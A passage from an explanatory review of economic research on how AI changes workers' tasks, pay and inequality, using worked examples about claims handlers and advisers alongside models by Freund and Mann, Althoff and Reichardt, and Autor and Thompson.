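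In the new data, combinations did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the work, whether compared with people alone or with the better of the person and the AI working alone. This supports dividing a job by task instead of having them do everything together. But Vaccaro and colleagues tested many features of the experiments one at a time without correcting for the number of tests. The experiments that divided the work may also have differed in other ways, so the result is a reason to test the division of labour directly.

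Only 171 of the 1,955 results allow a comparison with the AI alone. Most researchers still ask only whether AI helps people. That question becomes less useful to a firm as AI improves, because AI will outperform people at more tasks, and people have tended to make the results worse on such tasks.

### Why "low-skill workers gain most" is too coarse

Researchers mean different things by "low-skill". Brynjolfsson and colleagues looked at experience and past performance, while Cruces and colleagues looked at education. IG Group's data scientists were highly skilled, but not at writing marketing articles. A worker could be low-skill by one of these measures and not by another, and none of them shows which part of a task a person finds difficult.

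Even a perfect measure of overall productivity would not show this. Suppose Ana and Ben have a colleague, Iris, who needs 30 minutes for research and 30 for advice. As before, supervising the AI's research takes each of them 20 minutes.

| | Cases a day without AI | Cases a day with AI | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iris | 8 | 9.6 | 20% |
| Ana | 5.3 | 9.6 | 80% |
| Ben | 5.3 | 6 | 12.5% |

An experimenter who grouped Ana and Ben as the weaker advisers would find that their combined output rose by 46 percent, against 20 percent for Iris. Ben gains less than Iris and falls further behind her, even though the group result looks like strong compression. If the firm instead had nine advisers like Ben and one like Ana, the weaker group's output would rise by only 19 percent, and the gap between the two groups would no longer narrow in percentage terms. The results differ only because the mix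 of weaknesses has changed, since the AI and the task are the same.

Benzell and Myers (2026) reach a similar conclusion with a formal model. Cruces and colleagues cite it as a way to reconcile the conflicting experiments. In the model, AI's effect on inequality depends on how strongly workers' skills at different tasks are correlated and on what the AI can do. As AI improves, inequality can switch from falling to rising, or the reverse.

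To test the prediction properly, researchers would have to measure each person's skill at each part of a task before giving anyone AI. They would also need to measure how well each person corrects the AI's work and how well the AI does alone. The Procter & Gamble and IG Group experiments come closer than most, but they use a person's job as a stand-in for their skills. A data scientist who writes a popular blog would count as a distant outsider at IG Group, although she might edit the AI's draft very well.

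Most of these experiments were also short. The one in Argentina took participants about 21 minutes, and the one at Procter & Gamble took a day. Neither could measure whether people get better at using AI over months, or whether they lose skills they no longer practise. AI systems have changed too. GPT-4.1 answered questions in a chat window, whereas a current agent could read the report, write the reply and check it without waiting for instructions. People would then have different work to do than these experiments tested.

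Finally, the experimenters decided who had AI, gave them direct access to the tool and trained some participants. In Argentina, 81 percent of the less educated participants and 86 percent of the more educated ones used AI when they could. At work, less skilled people have been slower to adopt it. Althoff and Reichardt estimate how much this affects the ratio of wages near the top of the pay scale to wages near the bottom. In their moderate scenario, AI reduces that ratio by 24 percent if everyone uses it, but by 15 percent once they allow for the higher cost of adoption for less skilled workers.

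Gains can also be larger among people who choose to use a research tool than in an experiment, because people like Ana are more likely than people like Ben to choose one.

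## Why coworkers with different skills gain or lose pay

The experiments measured how much people produced with AI, not what employers would pay them once everyone had it. Pay depends on what a worker's skills are worth in the tasks she still does once AI has taken over others, and on what other jobs would pay for the same skills. Freund and Mann model both. Their first version, from August 2025, held the price of each occupation's output fixed. In the 2026 revision, prices adjust as AI spreads, and some of the results changed.

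In the model, an occupation is a set of weights on tasks. Machines already do some of the tasks and the worker does the rest. Each worker has a skill at each task, which never changes, and every year she picks the occupation that offers her the best combination of pay and personal appeal. Her employer gets the most from her if she divides her time in proportion to the weights, so a task with a fifth of the weight takes one day of a five-day week. Her log wage in occupation *o* is

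*w*<sub>o</sub> = μ<sub>o</sub> + Σ<sub>τ</sub> *A*<sub>oτ</sub>*s*<sub>τ</sub> + ε,

where *A*<sub>oτ</sub> is the share of her time that task τ takes, *s*<sub>τ</sub> is her skill at it, μ<sub>o</sub> is an amount that everyone in the occupation gets, and ε is good or bad luck in that year. Skill is also in logs, so someone with a skill of 1 gets 2.7 times as much of a task done in an hour as someone with a skill of 0. Roy's fishers and hunters are the special case in which each occupation has only one task.

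### How losing a task changes pay

When AI takes over a task, the worker spreads the freed time over her other tasks in proportion to their weights. Let *A*\* be the share of time that the automated task took and *s*\* her skill at it. Let *R* be her average skill at the remaining tasks, weighted by the time each one takes. Her weighted skill was *A*\**s*\* + (1 − *A*\*)*R* before and is *R* afterwards, so the difference is

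job-transformation effect = *A*\* × (*R* − *s*\*).

*A*\* is the job's exposure, which is the same for everyone in that job, while *R* − *s*\* differs between workers.

Freund and Mann illustrate the change with an occupation whose five tasks have weights of (0.2, 0, 0.4, 0.1, 0.3). Suppose this is claims handling at an insurance company. Jill and Karl each spend one day a week checking documents, none repairing cars, two negotiating settlements, half a day arranging repairs and a day and a half talking to customers. AI then takes over the document checks. Dividing the other weights by 0.8, so that they add up to 1 again, gives (0, 0, 0.5, 0.125, 0.375).

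| | Skill at checking documents | Skill at every other task | Weighted skill before AI | Weighted skill with AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jill | 1 | 0.2 | 0.36 | 0.20 | −0.16 |
| Karl | 0 | 0.45 | 0.36 | 0.45 | +0.09 |

Jill and Karl have the same average skill across the five tasks, and they earned the same until AI arrived. Not counting any change that affects the whole occupation, Jill's pay then falls by 15 percent and Karl's rises by 9 percent. Karl now earns 28 percent more than Jill because she spends the freed day on work that he does better.

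Karl and Jill also both get the change in μ<sub>o</sub>, which combines the gain from having a machine check documents, the loss from paying for a machine instead of a person, and any change in the price of claims handling. Both gain if μ<sub>o</sub> rises by 0.2 and lose if it falls by 0.2. If the change is between −0.09 and 0.16, Karl gains and Jill loses. Karl's total change is 0.25 higher than Jill's whatever happens to μ<sub>o</sub>.

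These effects are much smaller than the effect on Hugo, whose income tripled when machines took over half of his tasks. In Hugo's job, doubling the time spent on all four tasks would multiply output by 16. Freund and Mann's weights add up to 1, so doubling the time spent on every task would only double output.

### Inferring skills from wages and job choices

Nobody records how good each worker is at each task, so Freund and Mann infer it from people's careers. In their example, software engineers only code, economists split their time equally between coding and writing, and μ<sub>o</sub> is zero in both occupations. Someone who earned a log wage of 3.0 as a software engineer must have a coding skill of 3.0, leaving luck aside. If she also earned 3.2 as an economist, her writing skill must be 3.4, because the average of 3.0 and 3.4 is 3.2. Someone who earned 3.2 but has only ever been an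 economist probably stayed away from software engineering because it would have paid her less, so her coding skill is probably below 3.2 and her writing skill above it.

Freund and Mann applied this reasoning to 6,033 Americans in the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth 1979 (NLSY79), which followed their jobs and wages until 2018. They sorted the jobs into 93 occupations, then used maximum likelihood to find the skill distribution that makes the observed wages and job choices most probable. This distribution gives the average skill at each task, how widely people differ in it, and which skills tend to go together.

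The method requires knowing every occupation's task weights in advance. O\*NET lists almost 19,000 tasks, too many to estimate a skill for each, so Freund and Mann used a language model to name the skills each task requires and an algorithm to group tasks with similar requirements into 38 clusters. Sanding rough spots on walls and lubricating the moving parts of crossing gates are in the same cluster because both take basic dexterity and attention to detail. Freund and Mann then used another language model to write a time diary for each occupation, and took the share of time spent on each cluster as its weight. A single cluster takes more than a quarter of the time in fewer than 30 percent of occupations, so nearly everyone would still have other tasks to do if AI took over one cluster.

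To check these diaries, the researchers had the model write some for a 2012 German survey in which workers had reported how they divide their time among 17 tasks. The model's time shares were highly correlated with the workers'. But the model may have learned from reports of such surveys during training, so the agreement is weaker evidence that its diaries are accurate for occupations nobody has surveyed.

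The diaries also give everyone in an occupation the same weights. If Jill's employer had her checking documents three days a week, her pay would reflect her unusual duties, but the estimation would attribute the difference to skill.

The model assumes that changing occupation costs nothing, which introduces another bias. A worker who stays in a job because moving is expensive looks like one whose skills suit only that job. Freund and Mann acknowledge that their estimates probably overstate how specialised skills are. That would exaggerate both the gains and the losses from job transformation.

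### How well the model fits the past

Freund and Mann ran their estimation on artificial careers generated from the estimated model, and it recovered the skills they had put in. This shows that the method works if the model is right. The model's fit to real data is mixed. The correlation between its employment shares and the actual ones is 0.94, but for average log wages by occupation it is only 0.49. Differences between occupations account for 30 percent of the variation in log wages in the data but only 13 percent in the model, so the model may overstate how much coworkers differ.

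The skill correlations support the same conclusion. The model's correlation between analytical and social skills is 0.10, at the bottom of the 0.1 to 0.7 range found in earlier research. When this correlation is lower, more workers are much better at one kind of task than at the other, and they stand to gain or lose more when AI takes over one kind.

The test most relevant to AI uses the spread of computers. Freund and Mann measured task weights separately for the years before and after 2000, then compared the model's pay and employment under the two sets of weights. With the later weights, social skills pay more, as Deming and others have found. Employment also shifts from middle-paid jobs to the best and worst paid, as it did in reality.

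This is good evidence that the model can calculate how wages change when tasks change. It doesn't show that anyone could have predicted the change in tasks, because the later weights describe what had already happened. The model was also estimated using wages from both periods, so the test isn't independent.

### What the model projects for AI

Freund and Mann project what would happen if language models took over a share of each task cluster. That share is the fraction of the cluster's O\*NET tasks that Eloundou and colleagues rated as fully automatable, and it is highest for processing information. Most clusters are therefore only partly automated. If AI did half of the document checks, for example, Jill would lose 0.07 and Karl would gain 0.04.

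The projections also assume that AI is only just good enough for firms to use it in every occupation. A better or cheaper AI would help everyone in an exposed occupation more, at least until prices adjusted, but it wouldn't change the gap between Jill and Karl. The model is therefore more reliable on who gains relative to whom than on how much workers gain overall.

On average, workers in moderately exposed occupations gain pay and those in highly exposed ones lose it. The average change for people who start in a given occupation is always within 0.4 log points of zero, a range from a loss of about a third to a gain of about a half. Freund and Mann attribute the difference between moderate and high exposure to how people choose their occupations, since most people are good at whatever takes up most of their working day. If a cook spends 5 percent of his time on paperwork, and his skill at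 it is 0.4 lower than his skill at the rest of the job, automating the paperwork raises his pay by 0.02 log points. If a records clerk spends 40 percent of her time processing records, and her skill at it is 0.3 higher than at her other tasks, automating it lowers her pay by 0.12 log points. When the researchers held task weights fixed, workers in moderately exposed occupations no longer had an advantage.

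These averages hide large differences among coworkers. The biggest gains and the biggest losses are both among people who stay in highly exposed occupations. Those who gain are like Karl, who became a claims handler for reasons other than his skill with documents. Most of those who lose would do no better elsewhere, because the other jobs that suit them use the same skill. If Jill's best alternative were a records office where checking documents took 40 percent of the time, her potential pay there would fall by 0.32, twice as much as in her current job. Freund and Mann call such workers "trapped". On average, they lose less than a quarter of their pay.

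People who move into highly exposed occupations gain pay. Suppose Lena manages a restaurant. Her skill is 0.5 at every claims-handling task except checking documents, where it is −1. Her weighted skill as a claims handler would have been 0.2 before AI, and with AI it is 0.5. If her work at the restaurant is worth 0.4 on the same scale, she changes jobs and gains 0.1.

The 2026 results differ here from the 2025 version, in which Freund and Mann found that people like Jill left and took large pay cuts, while people like Lena gained the most. Average pay also rose in the most exposed occupations in that version, even though it tended to fall for the people who had worked there before. McKay (2026), in *How much of your job will AI take over?*, describes a scenario from the 2025 version in which AI completely takes over the processing and analysis of records. In the newer projections, AI automates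 part of every cluster and prices can change, so the two sets of results answer different questions. Both sets show that a job's exposure is a poor guide to what will happen to the person doing it.

The model also projects that the returns to social skills and non-routine manual skills, such as an electrician's, will rise, while the return to analytical skills will fall. Freund and Mann measure the return to a skill as the increase in log wage associated with one more standard deviation of that skill. None of the three returns exceeds about 10 percent in any period, so they shift by several percentage points at most.

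Analytical skills are more common among high earners, so low earners gain more than high earners. The effect is small, with average pay changes across the pay scale ranging from a loss of about 1 percent to a gain of about 3 percent. Inequality could therefore barely change while many workers gain or lose far more than these averages.

All of these projections depend on Eloundou and colleagues' ratings, which predate current AI systems. With newer ratings, some moderately exposed occupations would become highly exposed, and their workers might lose on average instead of gaining. Newer ratings might also count as exposed more of the negotiating and coordinating that people like Karl are supposed to move into. The list of occupations that gain will therefore probably go out of date before the reasoning behind it does.

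### What the data show so far

The best evidence that workers shift their effort to other tasks comes from before generative AI. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market*, Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) studied American firms from 2010 to 2023. They identified each firm's uses of AI from the résumés of its AI specialists, then compared the wording with O\*NET tasks to see which tasks the AI might take over. When a task's exposure to AI at a firm rose by one standard deviation, the firm's relative demand for the skills tied to that task fell by 2 percent.

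An occupation's employment depended on both its average exposure to AI and how concentrated that exposure was in particular tasks. Suppose a job has five equally important tasks. AI could do a fifth of every task, or all of one task and none of the others. Average exposure is 20 percent either way, but only a worker who loses one whole task can move her time to tasks that AI doesn't affect. Freund and Mann's formula also distinguishes these cases. If AI does a fifth of every task, the task weights stay the same and there is no job-transformation effect.

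Hampole and colleagues found that raising average exposure by one standard deviation lowered an occupation's share of its firm's employment by about 14.5 percent over five years. Raising concentration by one standard deviation increased the share by about 7.5 percent, enough to offset about half of that loss. Firms don't adopt AI at random, so the researchers used differences in recruiting ties that firms had formed without AI in mind. Some firms had long recruited from universities that later produced many AI graduates, which made AI cheaper for them to adopt.

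Firms that adopted AI also grew faster, which offset most of the remaining losses across the economy. Even so, business, financial and engineering occupations lost nearly 2 percent of their employment share over five years.

These results support the idea that workers benefit when they can concentrate on the tasks AI leaves to them. But the results cover the number of jobs, not pay, and the workers in Hampole and colleagues' model all start out with the same skills, so they can't show whether Karl's pay rises while Jill's falls.

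Data on pay since generative AI arrived are less encouraging for exposed workers. *The Wage Effects of Generative AI* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2026) compares American occupations across industries. Moving from the 10th to the 90th percentile of exposure is associated with a 4.9 percent fall in wages and no detectable change in employment. The corresponding fall in starting wages, measured in a different dataset, is 10.8 percent. These results conflict with the 2025 projection that average pay would rise in the most exposed occupations. They fit the newer projection better, although it covers the people who start in an occupation, not those who hold the jobs later.

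Ahn and Carollo (2026) find in *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation* that since language models appeared, highly exposed Americans have changed what they do within their jobs more than other workers have, and their rate of switching jobs has fallen more. The change in activities is what we would expect from job transformation. The fall in switching is harder to interpret. In McKay's article, Mann expects people to change occupations more, because moving pays better when people differ widely in the skill that AI replaces. Exposed workers may be trapped like Jill, or there may be fewer openings for people like Lena.

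### How much depends on the assumptions

Jill's skills can't improve in the model. Freund and Mann fix them partly because the estimation would otherwise take too much computing, and partly because fixed skills allow simple formulas. But Jill now spends a quarter more time on each of her other tasks, so in reality she would probably get better at them. She would recover her old pay if her skill at them rose from 0.2 to 0.36, which means working about 17 percent faster. The projected losses are therefore more plausible for the first years after a change than for the rest of a career. Althoff and Reichardt let workers build skills in their model, so they can study how quickly workers can retrain. Freund suggests in McKay's article that people who chose analytical jobs because they learn easily may find the transition less hard.

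A more technical objection is that the production function, a type called Cobb–Douglas, implies that Jill and Karl spend the same time checking documents, although she is 2.7 times as fast. Freund and Mann chose it because it lets them take task weights directly from time diaries and gives a simple wage equation. It also means that automation does not by itself raise demand for the tasks that people still do.

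If every claim needed a fixed amount of each task, automation would raise that demand. Suppose someone with a skill of 0 at every task needs one day for document checks and four for everything else. With a free machine checking the documents, Jill could handle 11 percent more claims and Karl 39 percent more. The gap between them would widen by 0.22, close to the 0.25 in the original example. So in this case the production function hardly affects how much Karl gains relative to Jill, but it strongly affects whether Jill is worse off than before.

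The assumption that firms automate a task for everyone matters more. Freund and Mann make the automation choice the same for all occupations and skill levels to keep the model manageable. But if the price of claims handling stayed the same, a rival insurer could let Jill keep checking documents herself and pay her what she used to earn. If AI were worth using even for her, her output after paying for the machine would rise, and competition for workers would raise her pay too. So she loses pay only if the price falls as other people automate, or if firms can't treat her differently from Karl. Firms often can't, for example when a new system replaces the old one for the whole department.

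Assuming that AI reaches all occupations at once also makes it harder for Jill to avoid losing pay. Records offices and insurers may adopt AI years apart, because their data, budgets and legal duties differ. If the records office were slow to adopt it, she could move there and keep earning from her skill with documents until the office caught up.

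## When AI lowers the skill a task requires

In Freund and Mann's projections, Lena could leave her restaurant to handle insurance claims because AI had taken over the document checks, which she does badly. AI could also help her qualify by making the checks easier. If it explained each policy in plain language and pointed out the clauses that mattered, Lena could check documents herself while knowing much less about insurance than the job would otherwise require. Althoff and Reichardt call this simplification, and in their model it is the main reason AI reduces wage inequality.

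Simplification and augmentation both leave the task with the worker, but they help different people. Augmentation, such as a faster document viewer, raises everyone's output by the same percentage. Simplification helps only people who lack some of the skill the task requires. Jill already understands insurance policies, so the AI's explanations don't help her, and she now has to compete with Lena.

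### Matching skills to tasks

Althoff and Reichardt give each worker five skills: manual, mathematical, social, technical and verbal. Each task requires some level of each skill, on O\*NET's scale from 1 to 7. For reading, someone at level 2 can follow the instructions for filling in a form, and someone at level 6 can read a journal article about surgery. A worker who spends a share ℓ of her time on a task produces

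output = ℓ × γ × *f*(*h*, *r*),

where γ is how productive people are at the task in general, *h* is her skills and *r* is the task's requirements. Augmentation raises γ and simplification lowers *r*. If AI can automate a task, the model assumes that firms leave the whole task to the machine, which costs 27 percent less than a person.

The function *f* measures how well her skills match the task:

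*f*(*h*, *r*) = Π<sub>s</sub> *h*<sub>s</sub><sup>ω<sub>s</sub></sup> × exp(−η × min{*h*<sub>s</sub> − *r*<sub>s</sub>, 0}²).

The first part makes skilled people more productive at every task. Of the five skills, mathematical skill raises output the most, by 0.79 percent for each one percent increase in skill, and technical skill raises it the least, by 0.22 percent. The second part is a penalty that applies only to people who fall short of the skill requirement, and it grows with the square of the shortfall. Althoff and Reichardt estimate that η is 0.044, which gives the penalties below for a shortfall in one skill.

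| Steps below the requirement | Output compared with a qualified worker | Gain if AI lowers the requirement by one step |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 96% | 4.5% |
| 2 | 84% | 14% |
| 3 | 67% | 25% |

### Why people spend longer on what they do badly

A firm in the model divides each worker's time so that she produces as much as possible. The share of time she spends on task τ is

ℓ<sub>τ</sub> = θ<sub>τ</sub>(γ<sub>τ</sub>*f*<sub>τ</sub>)<sup>ρ−1</sup> / Σ<sub>k</sub> θ<sub>k</sub>(γ<sub>k</sub>*f*<sub>k</sub>)<sup>ρ−1</sup>,

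where θ is a task's importance, the sum covers all the tasks that people still do, and ρ measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. Althoff and Reichardt take a value of 0.49 from earlier research. Any value below 1 makes the tasks complements, and the negative exponent then gives more time to the tasks at which the worker is less productive.

Suppose Ana's two tasks are equally important and she is twice as productive at advice as at research. She should spend 59 percent of her day on research, because a shortage of research limits the value of her advice. Until she reaches that share, moving time from advice to research raises the total value of her work. Even at that share, she produces less research than advice. If advice could largely replace research, she should favour advice instead, as in Koren and colleagues' model.

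Help with a weak task therefore raises a worker's output more than the same help with a strong one. If AI made Ana 25 percent more productive at research, her total output would rise by 14 percent, compared with 9 percent for the same improvement in advice.

### How language models rated the tasks

Althoff and Reichardt estimated the model on the NLSY79, as Freund and Mann did, but they based their skill measures mostly on aptitude tests participants took when they were young.

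They also needed the skill requirements of each task, but O\*NET gives these only for whole occupations, so they had language models rate 19,530 tasks on 35 skills. Two human experts also rated a sample of economists' tasks. The models' average rating correlated at 0.70 with the experts' average, while the two experts' ratings correlated at 0.66 with each other.

Language models also rated what AI could do in three scenarios. In the slow scenario, which Althoff and Reichardt consider closest to AI's abilities in mid-2026, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that would take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all of the jobs that would take five days, and robots wash dishes as fast as people do. In the rapid scenario, AI does better than people at most mental and physical tasks.

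The main results use ratings from Qwen 2.5, an older model from Alibaba. By its estimates for the moderate scenario, AI would save 25 percent of the time an average task takes, automate 22 percent of tasks and lower skill requirements by 24 percent.

Althoff and Reichardt compared estimates of time saved with results from 20 experiments. The estimated saving was 30 percent for 17 of them, but the measured effects ranged from a 19 percent slowdown to a 65 percent increase in output, both among software developers. The estimates are roughly right on average, but they differ little between tasks where AI helps a lot and tasks where it doesn't.

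The researchers checked the simplification ratings against job adverts. They measured the expertise required in each advert by counting the words specific to one professional field. Before 2022, this measure followed the same trend in occupations with high and low predicted simplification. By early 2026, it had fallen by 0.4 standard deviations in occupations whose predicted simplification was one standard deviation higher. This supports the ratings, although employers in these occupations may also have started using AI to write their adverts in plainer language.

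### Higher wages and smaller differences

In the moderate scenario, average wages rise by 28 percent, and the 90–10 ratio (the 90th-percentile wage divided by the 10th-percentile wage) falls by 24 percent. The ratio falls by 13 percent in the slow scenario and 33 percent in the rapid one. These figures are long-run totals that compare an economy fully adjusted to AI with one that has no AI. The lowest-paid workers gain the most, and those at the 99th percentile gain almost nothing.

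The rise in average wages and the fall in inequality have different causes. Augmentation alone would raise average wages by 22 percent and automation alone by 8 percent. Simplification alone would lower them by 3 percent, because people who do easier work build up less skill, but without it inequality would rise slightly.

Augmentation has little effect on inequality partly because prices adjust. If one occupation becomes 10 percent more productive, it produces more and the price of its work falls. Given the response to prices that Althoff and Reichardt assume, its workers would earn only about 3.5 percent more relative to others, even before anyone else moved into it.

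All five skills become less valuable, with verbal skills losing the most value and manual and mathematical skills the least. New workers gain the equivalent of a 37 percent wage rise on average, and each extra point of verbal skill reduces that gain by 0.8 points. Engineering and architecture degrees gain value relative to other degrees, while law and philosophy degrees lose relative value. Freund and Mann projected instead that social skills would pay more and analytical skills less. In their model, AI takes over tasks and leaves people more time for social ones, but in Althoff and Reichardt's model, AI also makes the social tasks easier.

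Total pay grows most in construction and in building cleaning and maintenance, and shrinks in office support and in business and financial operations. Telemarketers are among the worst affected, because AI can automate all 12 of their tasks.

### What it costs to adopt AI

These projections assume that everyone uses AI. Althoff and Reichardt also ran a version in which using it has a cost, such as time spent on training and reorganising work. The firm gives AI to a worker only if

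(1 − *c*) × output with AI × Γ > output without AI,

where *c* is the share of output lost to the cost of adoption and Γ is the share of revenue left after paying for the machines. The estimates of *c* run from 0.28 for the quarter of workers who learn least easily to 0.22 for the quarter who learn most easily. AI must therefore raise output, net of machine costs, by 39 percent to be worthwhile for the first group and by 28 percent for the second.

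With these costs, the 90–10 ratio still falls by 15 percent in the moderate scenario, but average wages rise by only 0.3 percent. Most of the average gain disappears because the cost is high for everyone. The difference in cost between groups matters less, and halving or doubling it gives similar results.

The 0.3 percent figure is probably too pessimistic for the long run. Althoff and Reichardt inferred the costs from 2024 surveys by comparing AI use among people with different education levels in the same occupation. People who didn't use AI because their employer banned it, or because the tools were new, raised the estimated cost. The model also applies the cost for as long as the worker uses AI, although training is mostly a one-time expense. The researchers expect the costs to fall.

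### Why the model finds less inequality

The finding that AI reduces inequality depends mainly on the simplification ratings and the penalty for being underqualified. Since the penalty affects only people who fall short of a requirement, lowering the requirement can only help them catch up. The model could also handle AI that makes tasks harder, but in Qwen 2.5's ratings the average skill requirement doesn't rise for any task. The prompt asked for the requirements with and without AI in a single question, which may have encouraged Qwen to give a lower number for the requirement with AI.

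Some tasks probably become harder with AI. If AI writes the first draft, the person has to recognise what is wrong with it, which can take more knowledge than writing a passable draft. The technology specialists at IG Group used AI to write their marketing articles and still couldn't match the marketing specialists. But several experiments found larger gains among weaker workers, as one would expect from the simplification ratings.

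The size of the fall in inequality is also uncertain. Before AI, the 90–10 ratio is 2.96 in the model but 4.01 in the survey. The model leaves out differences by region, race and sex, among other things. If AI doesn't reduce those, the real ratio may fall by less than 24 percent. The projections cover only wages, so total incomes could become less equal if the owners of AI and other capital gain more than workers do.

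### More people qualify, but the job may pay less

Suppose Karl earns £200 a day handling claims and Lena earns £150 managing a restaurant. AI then simplifies claims handling so much that any restaurant manager can do it as well as Karl. Managers change jobs until both occupations pay the same, say £165. Pay becomes more equal, partly because Karl loses £35 a day. Lena gains £15 even if she stays in her restaurant, because restaurants now have fewer managers to choose from.

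In Althoff and Reichardt's moderate scenario, AI also makes Karl more productive in other ways, so his loss is only relative. Current workers gain the equivalent of a 15 to 45 percent rise in lifetime wages. The only workers who lose are a small group in a version without this augmentation.

The occupations that gain the most workers are often those whose relative wages fall the most. Among broad occupational groups, employment rises most and average wages fall most in engineering and the sciences. Average wages fall partly because less skilled newcomers bring them down, so the drop doesn't mean that engineers who were already there lost pay.

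Althoff and Reichardt see a similar pattern among American radiologists. Between 2016 and 2024, radiologists' employment grew by 23 percent, compared with 10 percent for all workers, while their pay grew by 30 percent, compared with 37 percent for all workers. But most of that period came before generative AI, and reading scans professionally requires years of medical training, so simplification is unlikely to be the main reason for the pattern.

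### Losing the expert or the inexpert part of a job

Automation can make a job easier by taking over its hardest task. In *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025), everyone in an occupation has to do all the tasks that machines don't, and people can do any task up to their level of expertise but none above it. When a machine takes over an occupation's expert tasks, less expert people can enter, so employment rises and pay falls. Employment falls and pay rises if the machine takes over the inexpert tasks instead, because fewer people are qualified for what remains.

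Their main example compares accounting clerks with inventory clerks. Computers took over routine work with figures in both jobs. Accounting clerks still had to solve problems that required specialised knowledge, while inventory clerks were left mostly with counting, stocking and weighing goods. Harford (2025) writes in *Whose job is safe from AI?* that the inventory clerks became "more like shelf-stackers".

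| | Accounting clerks | Inventory clerks |
|---|---|---|
| Workers in 1980 | 1.62 million | 0.54 million |
| Workers in 2018 | 1.11 million | 1.48 million |
| Change | −31% | +175% |
| Hourly pay in 1980 | $13.07 | $14.30 |
| Hourly pay in 2018 | $18.17 | $12.43 |
| Change | +39% | −13% |

In 1980, inventory clerks earned 9 percent more than accounting clerks, but by 2018 they earned 32 percent less.

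Two occupations are weak evidence, because other things changed too, such as the growth of online shopping, which created a lot of warehouse work. Autor and Thompson also acknowledge that employers may have needed fewer accounting clerks simply because each one got more done.

Their better evidence comes from comparing official descriptions of 303 occupations from 1977 and 2018 to find which tasks had disappeared and which were new. They measured the expertise each task required by how rare and specialised the words in its description were, which probably underrates tasks that are hard to do but easy to describe, such as calming an angry customer. When an occupation lost expert tasks or gained inexpert ones, its relative wages fell and its employment rose. The reverse happened when it lost inexpert tasks or gained expert ones. The number of tasks had a separate effect. Occupations that gained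 tasks grew in both pay and employment, while those that lost tasks shrank in employment but not in pay.

Automation has this effect in Althoff and Reichardt's model too, but it is small because their model treats underqualified people differently from Autor and Thompson's. Suppose Lena is one step short on one skill that a claims-handling task requires. In Autor and Thompson's model, she can't be a claims handler until that task is automated. In Althoff and Reichardt's model, she can already do the job, with about 4 percent less output on that task, so automating it changes little. Autor and Thompson's assumption suits jobs that require a licence or where mistakes are dangerous, while Althoff and Reichardt's suits most office work better.

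Autor and Thompson put all expertise on one scale, so their model can't distinguish Ana from Ben. It is better at explaining who can enter an occupation than which of two coworkers gains.

### Job adverts since ChatGPT

Bouke Klein Teeselink and Daniel Carey tested whether the same pattern holds for AI by analysing hundreds of millions of job adverts posted in 39 countries before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. According to King's College London's *Study identifies key elements which determine impact of AI on jobs* (2026), adverts fell an average of 6.1 percent in occupations where AI could automate many tasks. Wages rose where those tasks were the less skilled part of the job, as with a human resources specialist's paperwork, and fell where they were the more specialised part, as with junior software engineers.

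The wage comparison is between jobs with the same number of exposed tasks, Klein Teeselink told Singh (2026) in *Bouke Klein Teeselink on AI, Automation, & the Future of Work*. He called the evidence early. The effect isn't large. Steele and Cruz (2026), in *Helping People Choose Careers in the Age of AI*, describe wages in jobs with exposed low-skill tasks as "slightly higher" over the two and a half years after ChatGPT's release.

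The fall in adverts is harder to attribute to AI. It was larger in countries with stricter employment protection, perhaps because firms unsure how many people they will need avoid hiring workers who are hard to dismiss. If so, some of the fall came from uncertainty about AI rather than automation.

Remote work is another possible cause. *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025) finds that exposure to AI and the ability to work from home correlate at 0.82 across British occupations. The study used exposure ratings from nine language models, and after it controlled for remote work, higher exposure was associated with more job adverts after 2022, rather than fewer, in seven of the nine sets of ratings. Klein Teeselink and Carey's wage result is less open to this objection because it compares equally exposed jobs, but jobs whose expert tasks are exposed could still differ from the others in how much of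 the work people do from home.

German data don't show AI helping less expert workers catch up. *AI in Demand* (Storm, Gonschor and Schmidt, 2025) combined job vacancies with earnings records from 2017 to 2023 and found that experts gained from AI while non-experts often lost. Most of this period came before ChatGPT, so the AI in use then may have simplified tasks less than later AI does.

### Bottlenecks and crowded tasks

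In Althoff and Reichardt's scenarios, AI both raises average wages and reduces inequality. *Enhancing Worker Productivity Without Automating Tasks* (Agrawal, McHale and Oettl, 2026) shows that AI can do one without the other, even if it automates no tasks. In one of the paper's models, AI tools change which tasks people can do with their existing skills, and people then choose tasks based on pay. Productivity depends most on the tasks that few people can do, because these limit how much of the other work gets done. Inequality depends on how many people compete for a narrow set of tasks, which keeps their pay low.

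Suppose an insurance company has 100 workers who answer calls, settle claims or investigate fraud. Its output is the cube root of the product of the number of workers in each task. Each task receives a third of all pay, so people earn more in tasks that fewer people do.

| | Calls | Claims | Fraud | Output | 90–10 pay ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 70 | 22 | 8 | 100 | 3.2 |
| AI helps 7 claims staff investigate fraud | 70 | 15 | 15 | 108.5 | 4.7 |
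| AI helps 10 call handlers settle claims | 60 | 32 | 8 | 107.6 | 1.9 |

Both tools raise output by about 8 percent. The fraud tool relieves the worst bottleneck but leaves the same number of people answering calls. The remaining claims staff earn more because there are fewer of them. The claims tool lets people leave the crowded task, so the pay ratio falls.

In Agrawal and colleagues' other model, people need special expertise to use AI. When more people have it, better AI raises productivity by more and increases inequality by less, so training people to use AI would help with both. At the insurance company, by contrast, training more fraud investigators would raise output but could widen the pay gap, depending on whether the trainees came from claims or the call centre.

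## How delegating changes what workers can do

The insurance company could train more fraud investigators, but people learn to investigate fraud mainly by doing it. If AI handles the simple cases, trainees have fewer to learn from. Most of the models so far take a worker's skill profile as given and are used to work out who should do each task today. But a worker who delegates a task also gives up practice at it, which can change what she can do or check later. Althoff and Reichardt's model does include learning, and workers in it learn less when AI makes their tasks easier.

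### Maya's first year

Suppose Maya joins Ana's firm with no research experience. Like Ana, she needs 90 minutes for a case if she does everything herself and 50 if the AI does the research. In her first year, a senior colleague corrects all her work, so clients get sound advice whether or not she delegates the research. After that, she works alone and has the AI do the research. She notices the AI's mistakes if she practised research in her first year. Otherwise, a quarter of her cases go out with a serious error that makes them worthless.

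| | Sound cases a day in year 1 | Sound cases a day in each later year |
|---|---|---|
| Maya does the research herself in year 1 | 5.3 | 9.6 |
| Maya delegates research from the start | 9.6 | 7.2 |

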